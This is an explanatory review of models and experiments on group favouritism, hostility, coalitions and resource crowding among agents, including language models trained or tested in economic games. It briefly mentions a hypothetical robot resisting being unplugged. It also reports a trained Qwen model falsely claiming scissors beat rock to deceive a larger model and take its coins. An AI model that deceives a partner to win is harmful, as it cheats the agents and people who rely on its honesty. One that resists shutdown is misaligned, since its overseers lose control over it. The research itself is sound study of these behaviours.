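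When offspring settle beside their parents, neighbours are likely to share traits, especially if they also share a colour. In *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004) measured this relatedness in a close variant of the model with the same costs and benefits, where helping spreads if relatedness exceeds one third. After 25 generations, relatedness between neighbours of the same colour was 0.626. It then fell as the clusters grew, because offspring in a large cluster tend to settle further from their parents. By generation 2,000 it was 0.328, almost exactly the one-third threshold, and the share of agents that helped their own colour had stabilised. Relatedness between neighbours of different colours was −0.047, so selection never favoured helping them. When Axelrod and colleagues placed offspring at random instead, fewer than 2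 percent of agents were ethnocentric.

Favouring one's own colour therefore works in this model because it is a crude way of favouring relatives. With AI agents, the closest equivalent would be a firm that replaces its least successful agents with copies of the successful agents that worked beside them. If the firm instead drew replacements at random from everyone's agents, Hamilton's rule would give no reason to expect favouritism to spread.

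Hammond and Axelrod also concluded that a bias towards similar agents can promote cooperation. Their own figures show no such benefit in the standard case, where agents helped in 74.2 percent of encounters with colours and 75.3 percent without. Colours made more agents willing to help somebody, but most of those agents refused outsiders. Colours did raise cooperation in less favourable conditions. When Hammond and Axelrod doubled what an agent loses by helping, cooperation was 56.1 percent with colours and 14.0 percent without. When they instead made half of the meetings random, it was 57.5 percent with colours and 44.4 percent without. In the 2004 variant, colours raised cooperation from 15.6 to 91.0 percent even in the standard case. That model keeps the population at a fixed size and places offspring differently, so the benefit of favouritism seems to depend on details of how agents spread.

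*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* takes this objection further, reporting that agents cooperate more when the modeller removes groups altogether, and that the original findings are sensitive to assumptions about the environment in which the agents evolve. The models are good evidence that favouritism can evolve from a neutral start, but much weaker evidence that it makes a population better off.

### Hostility between groups

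Ethnocentric agents in the tag models ignore outsiders but never attack them. They act as if *a* were positive and *b* were zero in the earlier utility formula. Choi and Bowles (2007) asked in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* how hostility could evolve when fighting is dangerous and peaceful trade is profitable.

The model simulates 20 groups of 26 people, roughly the conditions of early human foragers. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either hostile to other groups ("parochial") or tolerant of them. An altruist gives up 0.01 points to produce 0.02 points for the group, but all 26 members share those points, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 points for every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026, while parochial people gain nothing. Selection within a group therefore works against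 both altruism and parochialism.

War can reverse this. In each generation, every group meets another, and the chance that the meeting turns hostile is

1 − (tolerant share of one group × tolerant share of the other)

If 90 percent of each group is tolerant, the chance of a hostile meeting is 19 percent. If only half of each group is tolerant, it is 75 percent. Only parochial altruists fight, since the other parochial people won't risk their lives for the group. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid battle. If fighters make up 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, a hostile meeting has a 20 percent chance of leading to war. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the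 winners' offspring replace the dead.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4 percent of people were parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Either condition could last a very long time, but the change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations. Neither altruism nor hostility could have survived alone, because altruism without hostility brought no conquests and hostile people who weren't altruistic didn't fight.

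The result depends on the rule that winners' offspring replace the losers. A parochial altruist would leave more descendants by becoming tolerant or by ceasing to contribute, even accounting for the greater risk that its group would be defeated. The traits survive because groups with many parochial altruists replace other groups. Larger groups and more migration weaken the effect because they make groups more alike. Choi and Bowles do not claim that genes for these traits exist, and they caution that teaching and experience can easily redirect human hostility towards outsiders.

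A contest between teams would therefore not be enough to produce this kind of tribalism in AI agents. Somebody would also have to repeatedly replace the losing team with copies of the winning one. The model also suggests that the number of fights is an unreliable measure of hostility. Wars were most frequent when 40 to 70 percent of people were parochial altruists and became rarer above that, because every group was then strong enough to deter the others. If AI agents rarely fight, they might be tolerant, or they might be hostile but deterred by each other's strength.

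### Coalitions and the core

Agents can also form groups by bargaining, without evolution or favouritism. Economists model this as a coalition game, which consists of a set of agents and the total payoff that each possible coalition can secure by acting together. A coalition's members may divide its total however they like. A division among all the agents is stable if no coalition could get more for its members by breaking away. The core of the game is the set of all stable divisions.

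Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, share a computing budget of 10 points, and any two of them can outvote the third. One agent alone can secure nothing, any two can secure all 10 points, and all three together also get 10. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be their shares. No pair has a reason to break away only if

*x* + *y* ≥ 10, *x* + *z* ≥ 10 and *y* + *z* ≥ 10

Adding these conditions counts each share twice, which gives 2 × (*x* + *y* + *z*) ≥ 30. The shares would have to total at least 15, but there are only 10 points to divide, so no division is stable.

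The bargaining could therefore go on indefinitely. Say X and Y agree to take 5 points each. Z, who has nothing, offers Y 6 points and keeps 4. That leaves X with nothing, so X offers Z an even split, which beats Z's 4 points. Y now has nothing and can tempt X away from Z by offering 6 points. All three agents are accepting the best offer available, though someone watching might see a series of betrayals.

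A larger prize for full cooperation would remove this instability. If all three agents together could secure 15 points, the only stable division would be 5 points each. With 18 points, many divisions would be stable, including 6 each, or 8 for one agent and 5 for each of the others. So the instability comes from the payoffs, and it would appear among agents of any temperament if they cared only about their own points.

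Each member here acts on the gain it expects, and the result assumes that any pair can make a binding agreement and leave an old one without penalty. If a member lost 5 points by leaving a coalition, the agreement between X and Y would hold, because Z can offer Y at most 10 points, which would leave Y with no more than the 5 it already has.

Loyalty would also stabilise the coalition. Suppose Y gives weight *a* to X's points and none to Z's. Staying is worth 5 + 5*a* to Y, and leaving is worth whatever Z offers, since X then gets nothing. With *a* = 0, any offer above 5 points succeeds. With *a* = 0.4, Z has to offer more than 7, and once *a* reaches 1, no offer Z can make is enough. An experimenter could estimate *a* by raising the offer step by step until Y leaves, after ruling out other reasons for staying, such as an instruction to keep promises.

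### Crowding without loyalty

Agents that share a scarce resource may split into groups even if they never communicate. Arthur (1994), *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the model, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong. For example, if everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar is packed.

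Arthur gave each simulated person several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged 60. On average, 40 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60 percent forecast fewer. These proportions held steady even as people switched rules.

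Crowding drives the split, but the bar is used evenly only if people follow different rules. *Segregation in a competing and evolving population* states that in this type of problem, agents that all follow one strategy will all act identically and lose. This matters for AI agents because many of them may run on the same model and read the same information.

The physicists Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what they called the minority game, in which each player chooses one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, describes the game as a simplified version of Arthur's bar problem with an odd number of players, so that there is always a minority.

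Before drawing conclusions from how agents share a resource, an observer needs to know how often chance alone would overload it. Suppose seven agents can use a service with three places, and each asks for a place with probability 3/7, independently of the rest. On average three agents ask. The probability that *k* of them ask is

C(7, *k*) × (3/7)^*k* × (4/7)^(7−*k*)

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of seven. Adding up the values for *k* = 4, 5, 6 and 7 gives about 0.35. So more than three agents ask in about 35 percent of rounds, exactly three ask in 29 percent, and fewer than three in 36 percent. An overload in every third round is therefore no sign of greed. Agents could reduce overloads to about 11 percent by asking with probability 2/7, but then only two would ask on average and places would often stand empty. Seven copies of one model that always decided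 alike would do much worse than chance, since either all of them would ask or none would. A later section describes simulations that give language models this kind of problem.

The agents can do better than chance by settling into fixed habits. Suppose nobody gets a place when more than three ask. An agent that asks will then succeed if at most two of the other six also ask, which happens 49 percent of the time. If one of those six starts asking in every round, the chance of success falls to 29 percent. If one of them stops asking instead, it rises to 63 percent. An agent that settles into either habit therefore encourages the others to do the opposite.

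If agents repeat what has worked for them, small accidental differences can grow until three agents always request the service and four never do. No agent can then gain by changing its behaviour alone, because a regular user that stopped would lose its place, and a fourth agent that made a request would cause an overload and get nothing. An observer might suspect that the three are a clique, although none of the seven takes into account who the others are.

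*Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* found a similar split in larger populations. In its version of the minority game, each agent has its own probability of following a prediction based on recent outcomes, and otherwise does the opposite. Agents adjust this probability according to how well they do. Although they have similar abilities and information, they separate into a group that almost always follows the prediction and a group that almost never does.

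A game with three players shows why such fixed habits can help. Suppose one player always chooses left, another always chooses right, and the third flips a coin. The coin-flipper always ends up in the majority with one of the others, so it loses every round. The players with fixed habits each win half the time.

The split can benefit the whole population. *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game* reports that the two groups win about equally often and that nearly half of all agents win in each round, about as many as the rules allow. It attributes this to the agents cooperating indirectly, without agreeing to anything.

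Agents may stop dividing into two types when the penalty for losing exceeds the reward for winning. *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* found that under these harsh conditions they instead cluster around indecisive behaviour. *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, by Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, replied that this clustering is drastically weaker than the split that occurs under generous conditions, and that it vanishes as the reward for winning approaches zero. Both papers accept that the split occurs when the reward is large enough.

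### Recognising the models in AI agents

More than one of these processes could operate among the same AI agents. A coalition might recruit by label, or agents separated by crowding might later start to favour their own side. An observer therefore needs more evidence than the existence of two groups to tell which processes are at work.

| Model | What drives the grouping | Sign in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
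| Tags | Agents help those with the same mark, and copies of successful agents work near the originals | Agents help strangers who share their mark, even when nobody can return the favour; the bias fades over generations if copies work in random places |
| Conflict between groups | Copies of the winning group replace the losing group | Agents give up points both to help insiders and to harm outsiders, and become more inclined to do so after many rounds of replacement |
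| Coalitions | Members expect to gain by acting together | Agents change partners for a slightly better offer, whatever mark the new partner has |
| Crowding | Each agent does better by avoiding what the others choose | Agents split into regular users and abstainers without exchanging messages; if a regular user leaves, an abstainer can take its place without opposition |

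## Experiments in which rewards train agents to share or compete

In the models described so far, the modeller wrote the rules that agents followed. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter instead chooses how agents are rewarded, and they learn how to get the reward, a number that depends on what happens when they act. As an agent tries actions, an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely. If the experimenter changes only the reward, any change in behaviour comes from the reward.

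### Why separate learners stop cooperating

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns an agent one more point than cooperating, whatever its partner does. Training each agent to increase its own reward makes both more likely to defect, and they end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

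Repeated play could prevent this, because a partner that retaliates makes defection unprofitable. But agents that learn independently treat each other as part of the environment, so neither considers how its choices will change what the other learns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that small neural networks trained this way in a 1996 experiment tended to end up always defecting. A 2018 algorithm called LOLA avoided the problem by modeling how the opponent learns. Its agents discovered tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

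### Scarcity and aggression

Outside simple games, an agent has to learn both whether to cooperate or compete and how to do it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied this with two video games. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, which earns no points but removes the other agent from the game for a while after two hits.

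After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly and a hit agent stayed away for a long time, but less if apples were plentiful. Agents got no reward for hurting each other, so *b* was zero in the earlier utility formula. They attacked because removing a rival left more apples for them, much as Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, which fits this explanation, since an attacker gets the extra apples only later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

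In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more when Leibo and colleagues increased the bonus for joint captures or the distance within which a wolf could share the reward. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting, and others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

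Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks helping agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Greater ability therefore had no fixed effect on selfishness. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about modern models.

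### Rewards that depend on what others get

If rewarding agents for their own points makes them selfish, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, using two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly in both games.

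Hughes and colleagues then gave agents a reward based on an economic model of fairness:

adjusted reward = own reward − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which others are behind)

Each average covers all the other players, counting as zero anyone who isn't ahead (for the first penalty) or behind (for the second). Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first penalty envy and the second guilt.

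In the four-player public goods game introduced earlier, a player that free-rides while the others contribute ends with 25 points to their 15. With guilt but no envy, its adjusted reward is 25 − 10*β*, compared with 20 if it contributes, so it contributes if *β* is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if only two of the others contribute, and to 1.5 if only one does. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation in a group where most players already cooperate, but it is much less effective at starting it.

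The results in Cleanup were similar. Groups of five guilty agents collected many apples, and two of them regularly did most of the cleaning. But Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents had to make up a large part of the group, because other agents could exploit them.

Envy worked better in Harvest. Agents in both games could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points, and an envious agent had a reason to fine anyone who got ahead by overharvesting. One envious agent out of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, although the fines wasted a lot of reward. Envy works like a negative weight on the payoffs of those who are ahead, so this agent would look hostile in a log of its fines, even though the group did better with it.

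Both penalties also made learning easier. Damage to an orchard takes time to appear, but the guilt and envy penalties applied as soon as agents received unequal rewards. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The penalties may therefore have helped as much by giving agents early feedback as by discouraging inequality.

Another approach is to set the balance between an agent's own reward and other agents' rewards directly. Psychologists call a person's preferred balance their social value orientation and express it as an angle, *θ*. A simple version is:

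utility = own reward × cos *θ* + others' average reward × sin *θ*

At 0 degrees, the agent counts only its own reward. At 90 degrees, it counts only the others' average reward, and at 45 degrees it gives the two equal weight. In the same public goods game, contributing a point takes a net half point from the player and gives half a point to each of the others. The player gains utility only if

½ × sin *θ* > ½ × cos *θ*

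which means that *θ* must be above 45 degrees. This is the same condition as the earlier one that *a* must exceed one third when all three partners are in the player's group, because the weight on the average is spread over three players. The 45-degree threshold is specific to a pool that returns half of each point to every player. For *N* players and a pool multiplied by *r*, the condition is tan *θ* > *N*/*r* − 1. If the experimenter triples a four-player pool instead of doubling it, the threshold falls to about 18 degrees.

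McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead treated the angle as a target. They computed the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, then penalised the agent in proportion to the gap between this angle and its target. An agent with a target of 45 degrees therefore prefers equal rewards, whether they are high or low. In the public goods game, it would incur no penalty if everyone contributed and ended with 20 points, or if nobody contributed and everyone kept 10.

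This may help explain the results from McKee and colleagues' version of Cleanup. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. Populations with a target of 0 degrees had an average collective return of −9.9 points. Those with a target of 45 degrees did hardly better, at 1.1, but those with 90 degrees reached 563.8. In a variant of Harvest, the corresponding figures were 587.6, 665.9 and 1,552.7.

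McKee and colleagues also mixed agents with different targets. Mixed populations with an average target of 75 degrees earned far more than uniformly altruistic ones in Cleanup, at 1,938.5 points, but less than them in the Harvest variant, at 1,167.9. In the uniformly altruistic populations, a small proportion of agents received most of the reward, even when collective returns were high. McKee and colleagues had chosen the size of the penalty by testing it on altruistic agents, which may have favoured those agents in the comparison.

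Some of these rewards gave agents a reason to make others worse off. An envious agent benefited from fining anyone who was ahead of it. Under McKee and colleagues' formula, an agent with a target of 45 degrees could also shrink its penalty by lowering the rewards of others who were ahead. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a stronger rivalry, the competitive orientation, in which a person tries to maximise the difference between their own outcome and other people's. Tajfel's schoolboys did something similar for their groups. McKee and colleagues tested only angles from 0 to 90 degrees, which exclude the competitive orientation. They also averaged the rewards of all the other players, but an experimenter could try to train a tribal agent by averaging only the rewards of agents with the same label.

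### Learning to form an alliance

Agents that care only about their own reward can still benefit from acting together, but the coalition games described earlier assume that they can make binding agreements. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents would learn to form alliances without such agreements.

One of their games, Matching, has three players who each choose one of two options. If all three choose the same option, each gets a third of a point. If one player chooses differently, it gets nothing and the others get half a point each. If one player always chooses left, the other two would do best by both choosing right, which would give them half a point each and the first player nothing.

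An agent that chooses right alone gets nothing. If its partner chooses right with probability *q*, choosing right earns *q*/2 on average, while choosing left earns *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/3. Left is better unless the partner is certain to choose right, when the two are equal. The agents therefore learned to go along with the stubborn player and got a third of a point each.

They did worse in Odd One Out, where a player wins the whole point by choosing differently from the other two. If one player always chooses left, the others could each choose left three quarters of the time and average 3/8 of a point. Instead, both learned to avoid left to be the odd one out, so the player who always chose left won the whole point.

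Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games and found that 54 percent contained a dilemma of this kind. They then let agents offer each other contracts in a simple model of economic competition, and these agents outperformed those that couldn't. Independent learners may therefore be too selfish to form even a coalition that would benefit them. A faction among such agents suggests that they could commit to one another or learned under a different reward.

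### Training language models on their own payoffs

These agents started with no knowledge of social behaviour. Language models have learned from human writing, and developers often train them further to be helpful, so one might expect them to keep cooperating. Piche and colleagues tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They had copies of each model play against each other and rewarded each player for its own points.

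One of the three games Piche and colleagues used was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They left out its name and called the actions A and B to make it harder for models to recognise the game from their training text. All the models started out more cooperative than a purely greedy player and became greedy as training continued. In a second game, players divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each player, and the models learned to ask for as much as possible of everything.

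In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages before dividing ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. After talking, both state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Since each player is equally likely to have the winning hand, both do best over many rounds if the one who values the coins more always takes them all. Each then averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

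Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with two different rewards. Copies rewarded for their own points learned the greedy strategy. They told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin. Copies rewarded for the *sum* of both players' points learned to share almost perfectly, but they did badly against the greedy copies.

Piche and colleagues also tested a method called Advantage Alignment, which tries to make agents cooperate without letting others exploit them. An action's advantage is how much better things turned out after it than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses, in simplified form:

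own advantage + *c* × partner's advantage × sum of the agent's own recent advantages

where *c* is a positive constant. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.6, or 0.1, so training makes this generous action more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.1 and the action becomes less likely. The agent learns to be generous when the game has been going well for it and to withdraw its generosity when it hasn't.

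The average points per round in Trust-and-Split show the effect:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of points | Sum of points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Own points | Sum of points | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
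| Advantage Alignment | Sum of points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents and did fairly well with one another. They also somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated, so their cooperation looks more like reciprocity than benevolence. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximize its own points against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most.

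However, the method was unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. In all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo3 7B, training broke down and the model produced malformed text. Piche and colleagues used the same settings for Olmo3 as for Qwen, so better settings might have helped.

A selfishly trained model can also exploit a much larger one. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They did not train the larger model, and they set it to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to outscore the larger one. In some rounds it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Models trained with the same kind of reward against copies of themselves had been honest about their hands.

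Rewarding a whole team doesn't necessarily teach language models to work together. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games in which players have hidden roles and try to influence votes. Training on wins and losses alone did not reliably improve the models' social skills, probably because it is hard to tell from the final result which remarks helped. The models improved when Yu and Li trained players on the same side together and also rewarded them for reading and influencing others.

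### Whether the behaviour carries over

A model that learns to cooperate in one game may have learned a general tendency or only a habit that suits that game. Piche and colleagues mostly tested their agents with new opponents in the same game, so their results don't settle this. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, looked for effects in other games. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several rewards. A selfish reward counted only the model's own points, and a utilitarian one counted both players' points. A deontological reward, based on a rule about conduct, penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Another reward combined this penalty with the model's own points.

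Tennant and colleagues found that training with a moral reward could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other simple two-player games, but not in every case. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the prisoner's dilemma to show that the model had learned anything general. If the training game and the new game both offer two actions and reward similar choices, a model that has only learned to pick the cooperative action could appear to be following a moral principle.

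In a more demanding test, *Pedagogical Games* trained models on purely numerical games with moral rewards and then placed them in unrelated interactive environments. One model took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions there, but only after training on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited its ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games had no such effect, so a model's good behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor predictor of how it will act elsewhere.

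Developers can also train a model to play selfishly or morally by using examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes computing what a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated one would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where players take turns, then training versions of GPT-4o on examples of those choices. Because a model could learn selfish play either way, it is risky to infer from a finished model's behaviour how its developer trained it.

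### From game rewards to commercial training

The experiments show that a developer can unintentionally make a model greedy by rewarding it for its own results when those results come at others' expense, but they don't show how often commercial training does this. Developers reward models for things such as solving coding problems or pleasing users, and a better solution to a coding problem doesn't usually come at anyone's expense.

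Piche and colleagues point out that developers train current agents as if any other agents were a fixed part of the environment. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing jobs quickly on a computing cluster that it has to itself. Taking every available processor is harmless there and earns more reward. If the agent keeps this habit on a shared cluster, it will look greedy even though it never learned to compete. An agent trained on a crowded cluster might learn to take processors from others deliberately. The two agents would behave alike at first. Some experience of sharing might be enough to correct the first one, but only if its new reward accounted for the delays it caused others.

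Commercial models also go through many kinds of training, and later stages may weaken or reverse what earlier ones taught. The experiments with language models mostly involved small models and a few simple games, so they can't show how much selfishness would remain after training on a mixture of thousands of tasks. Reinforcement learning might be why some reasoning models free-ride in money games, but these models also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with rewards.

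A developer could test this by training two copies of a commercial model on the same tasks in shared environments. The developer would reward the first copy only for its own results, and would subtract from the second copy's reward any losses it caused to others. If the first copy then kept more for itself than the second in games that neither had seen, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

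## Experiments with money games played by language models

Outsiders usually can't see how a developer trained a commercial model, but they can give the finished model points and see whether it keeps or shares them. Economists have long run such games with people. In most of these games, it is easy to work out what a purely self-interested player would do, so an experimenter can check how well self-interest predicts a model's choices.

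### Giving with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used the public goods game with groups of four and a doubled pool, as in the earlier example. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, it contributed about 60 percent less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 percent of games. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 57.7 percent.

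They then compared five pairs of models in six games. Three of the games measure giving: the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 100 points so that the partner receives 200, and the dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points with a partner who has none. The other three measure whether a model will give up points to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, it can reject a low offer, which leaves both players with nothing. In second-party punishment, it can give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who did not return its gift. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who took points from someone else.

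One model in each pair answers directly. The other is a reasoning model, which writes out extended reasoning before it answers. The table shows results from four of the games, with 100 trials each:

| Model | Contributed to the pool | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game | Punished for a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 49.6 points | 98% |
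| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% | 42.0 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% | 29.7 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 48.8 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 27.6 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41.0 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 93% | 96% | 32.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64% | 100% | 50.0 | 100% |
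| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 9.9 | 59% |

In every pair, the reasoning model gave less in all three giving games. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the most informative because each compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off, while GPT-4o and o1 could differ in other ways. The effect depends heavily on the model. Reasoning stopped Qwen3-30B from cooperating at all but hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

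Self-interest predicts these choices poorly, even for the reasoning models. A purely self-interested player gives nothing in any game and never pays to punish a stranger. DeepSeek-R1 behaved that way in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. But it gave away 28 points in the dictator game and paid 6 points to punish on somebody else's behalf every time.

If a player instead gives everyone else's points the same weight in the earlier utility formula, it should contribute to this pool when that weight is above one third, as before. The threshold is one half in the prisoner's dilemma and one in the dictator game, so a player that gives in the dictator game should also give in the others. DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite. A player that feels guilty about being ahead might give to a partner with nothing but refuse to contribute to a pool if it expects others not to contribute. But under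 the earlier guilt formula, it would give either half its points or none, and DeepSeek-R1's gifts mostly stayed close to 28.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures match a group's gain over the 4,000 points its players would have had by keeping everything. The maximum gain was also 4,000 points. With the original 4,000 points included, the totals would be about 7,900 and 4,700.

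In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two of each model, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent. Every o1 that replaced a GPT-4o lowered the group's total. A firm that compared the two models in a mixed group might therefore pick o1 for its higher score, then earn less once all its agents ran on o1.

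### Paying to reward and punish

Human groups often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders, though the punisher gives something up for everyone else's benefit. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Every agent also received another 20 tokens, which members of one group could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

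Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that does not write out extended reasoning, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, or 94 percent. People contributed an average of 18.3 tokens in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based theirs on. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models contributed a little under half on average, ranging from 27 to 63 percent depending on the version.

These averages conceal four patterns:

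- Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 built up high contributions and kept them up. All but GPT-4o-mini almost always joined the group that allowed sanctions.
- o1-mini contributed less and less, left the group that allowed sanctions, and ended by contributing nothing.
- o3-mini, set to low or medium reasoning effort, contributed roughly the same middling amount whatever happened.
- o1-preview, and o3-mini at high effort, swung between contributing and keeping.

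Only o1-mini became a steady free-rider. At medium effort, o3-mini always contributed more than 5 tokens, so its low average came from rigidity rather than free-riding. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. In contrast, GPT-4o contributed less when Li and Shirado made it reason for longer.

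At high effort, o3-mini earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if no agent had contributed or sanctioned. Under the rules, an average contribution of 12.6 tokens should have earned each agent about 47.5. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishments must have destroyed the missing 10 or so. These agents lowered their own earnings as well as each other's, which is hard to call selfish unless they expected punishment to raise later contributions. Every model rewarded more than it punished, unlike people in the original experiment, who did the opposite.

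Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked agents to explain their choices. An o1-mini agent wrote that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain" was to free-ride. A Llama agent that contributed all 20 tokens wrote that this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, so the Llama agent was wrong unless rewards from other members made up the difference. If its explanation was accurate, the two agents had the same aim and o1-mini was just better at arithmetic. But across all the explanations, cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among agents that grew more cooperative than among agents that increasingly defected.

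### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all these models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) nearly repeats the earlier work with newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2). These models' choices depended more on their partner's strategy than those of older models without reasoning. The newer models also cooperated every time in the harmony game, in which cooperating earns the most whatever the partner does. The models without reasoning did not. A selfish player would also cooperate in this game, so the result suggests that the newer models understood the payoffs, not that they were kinder.

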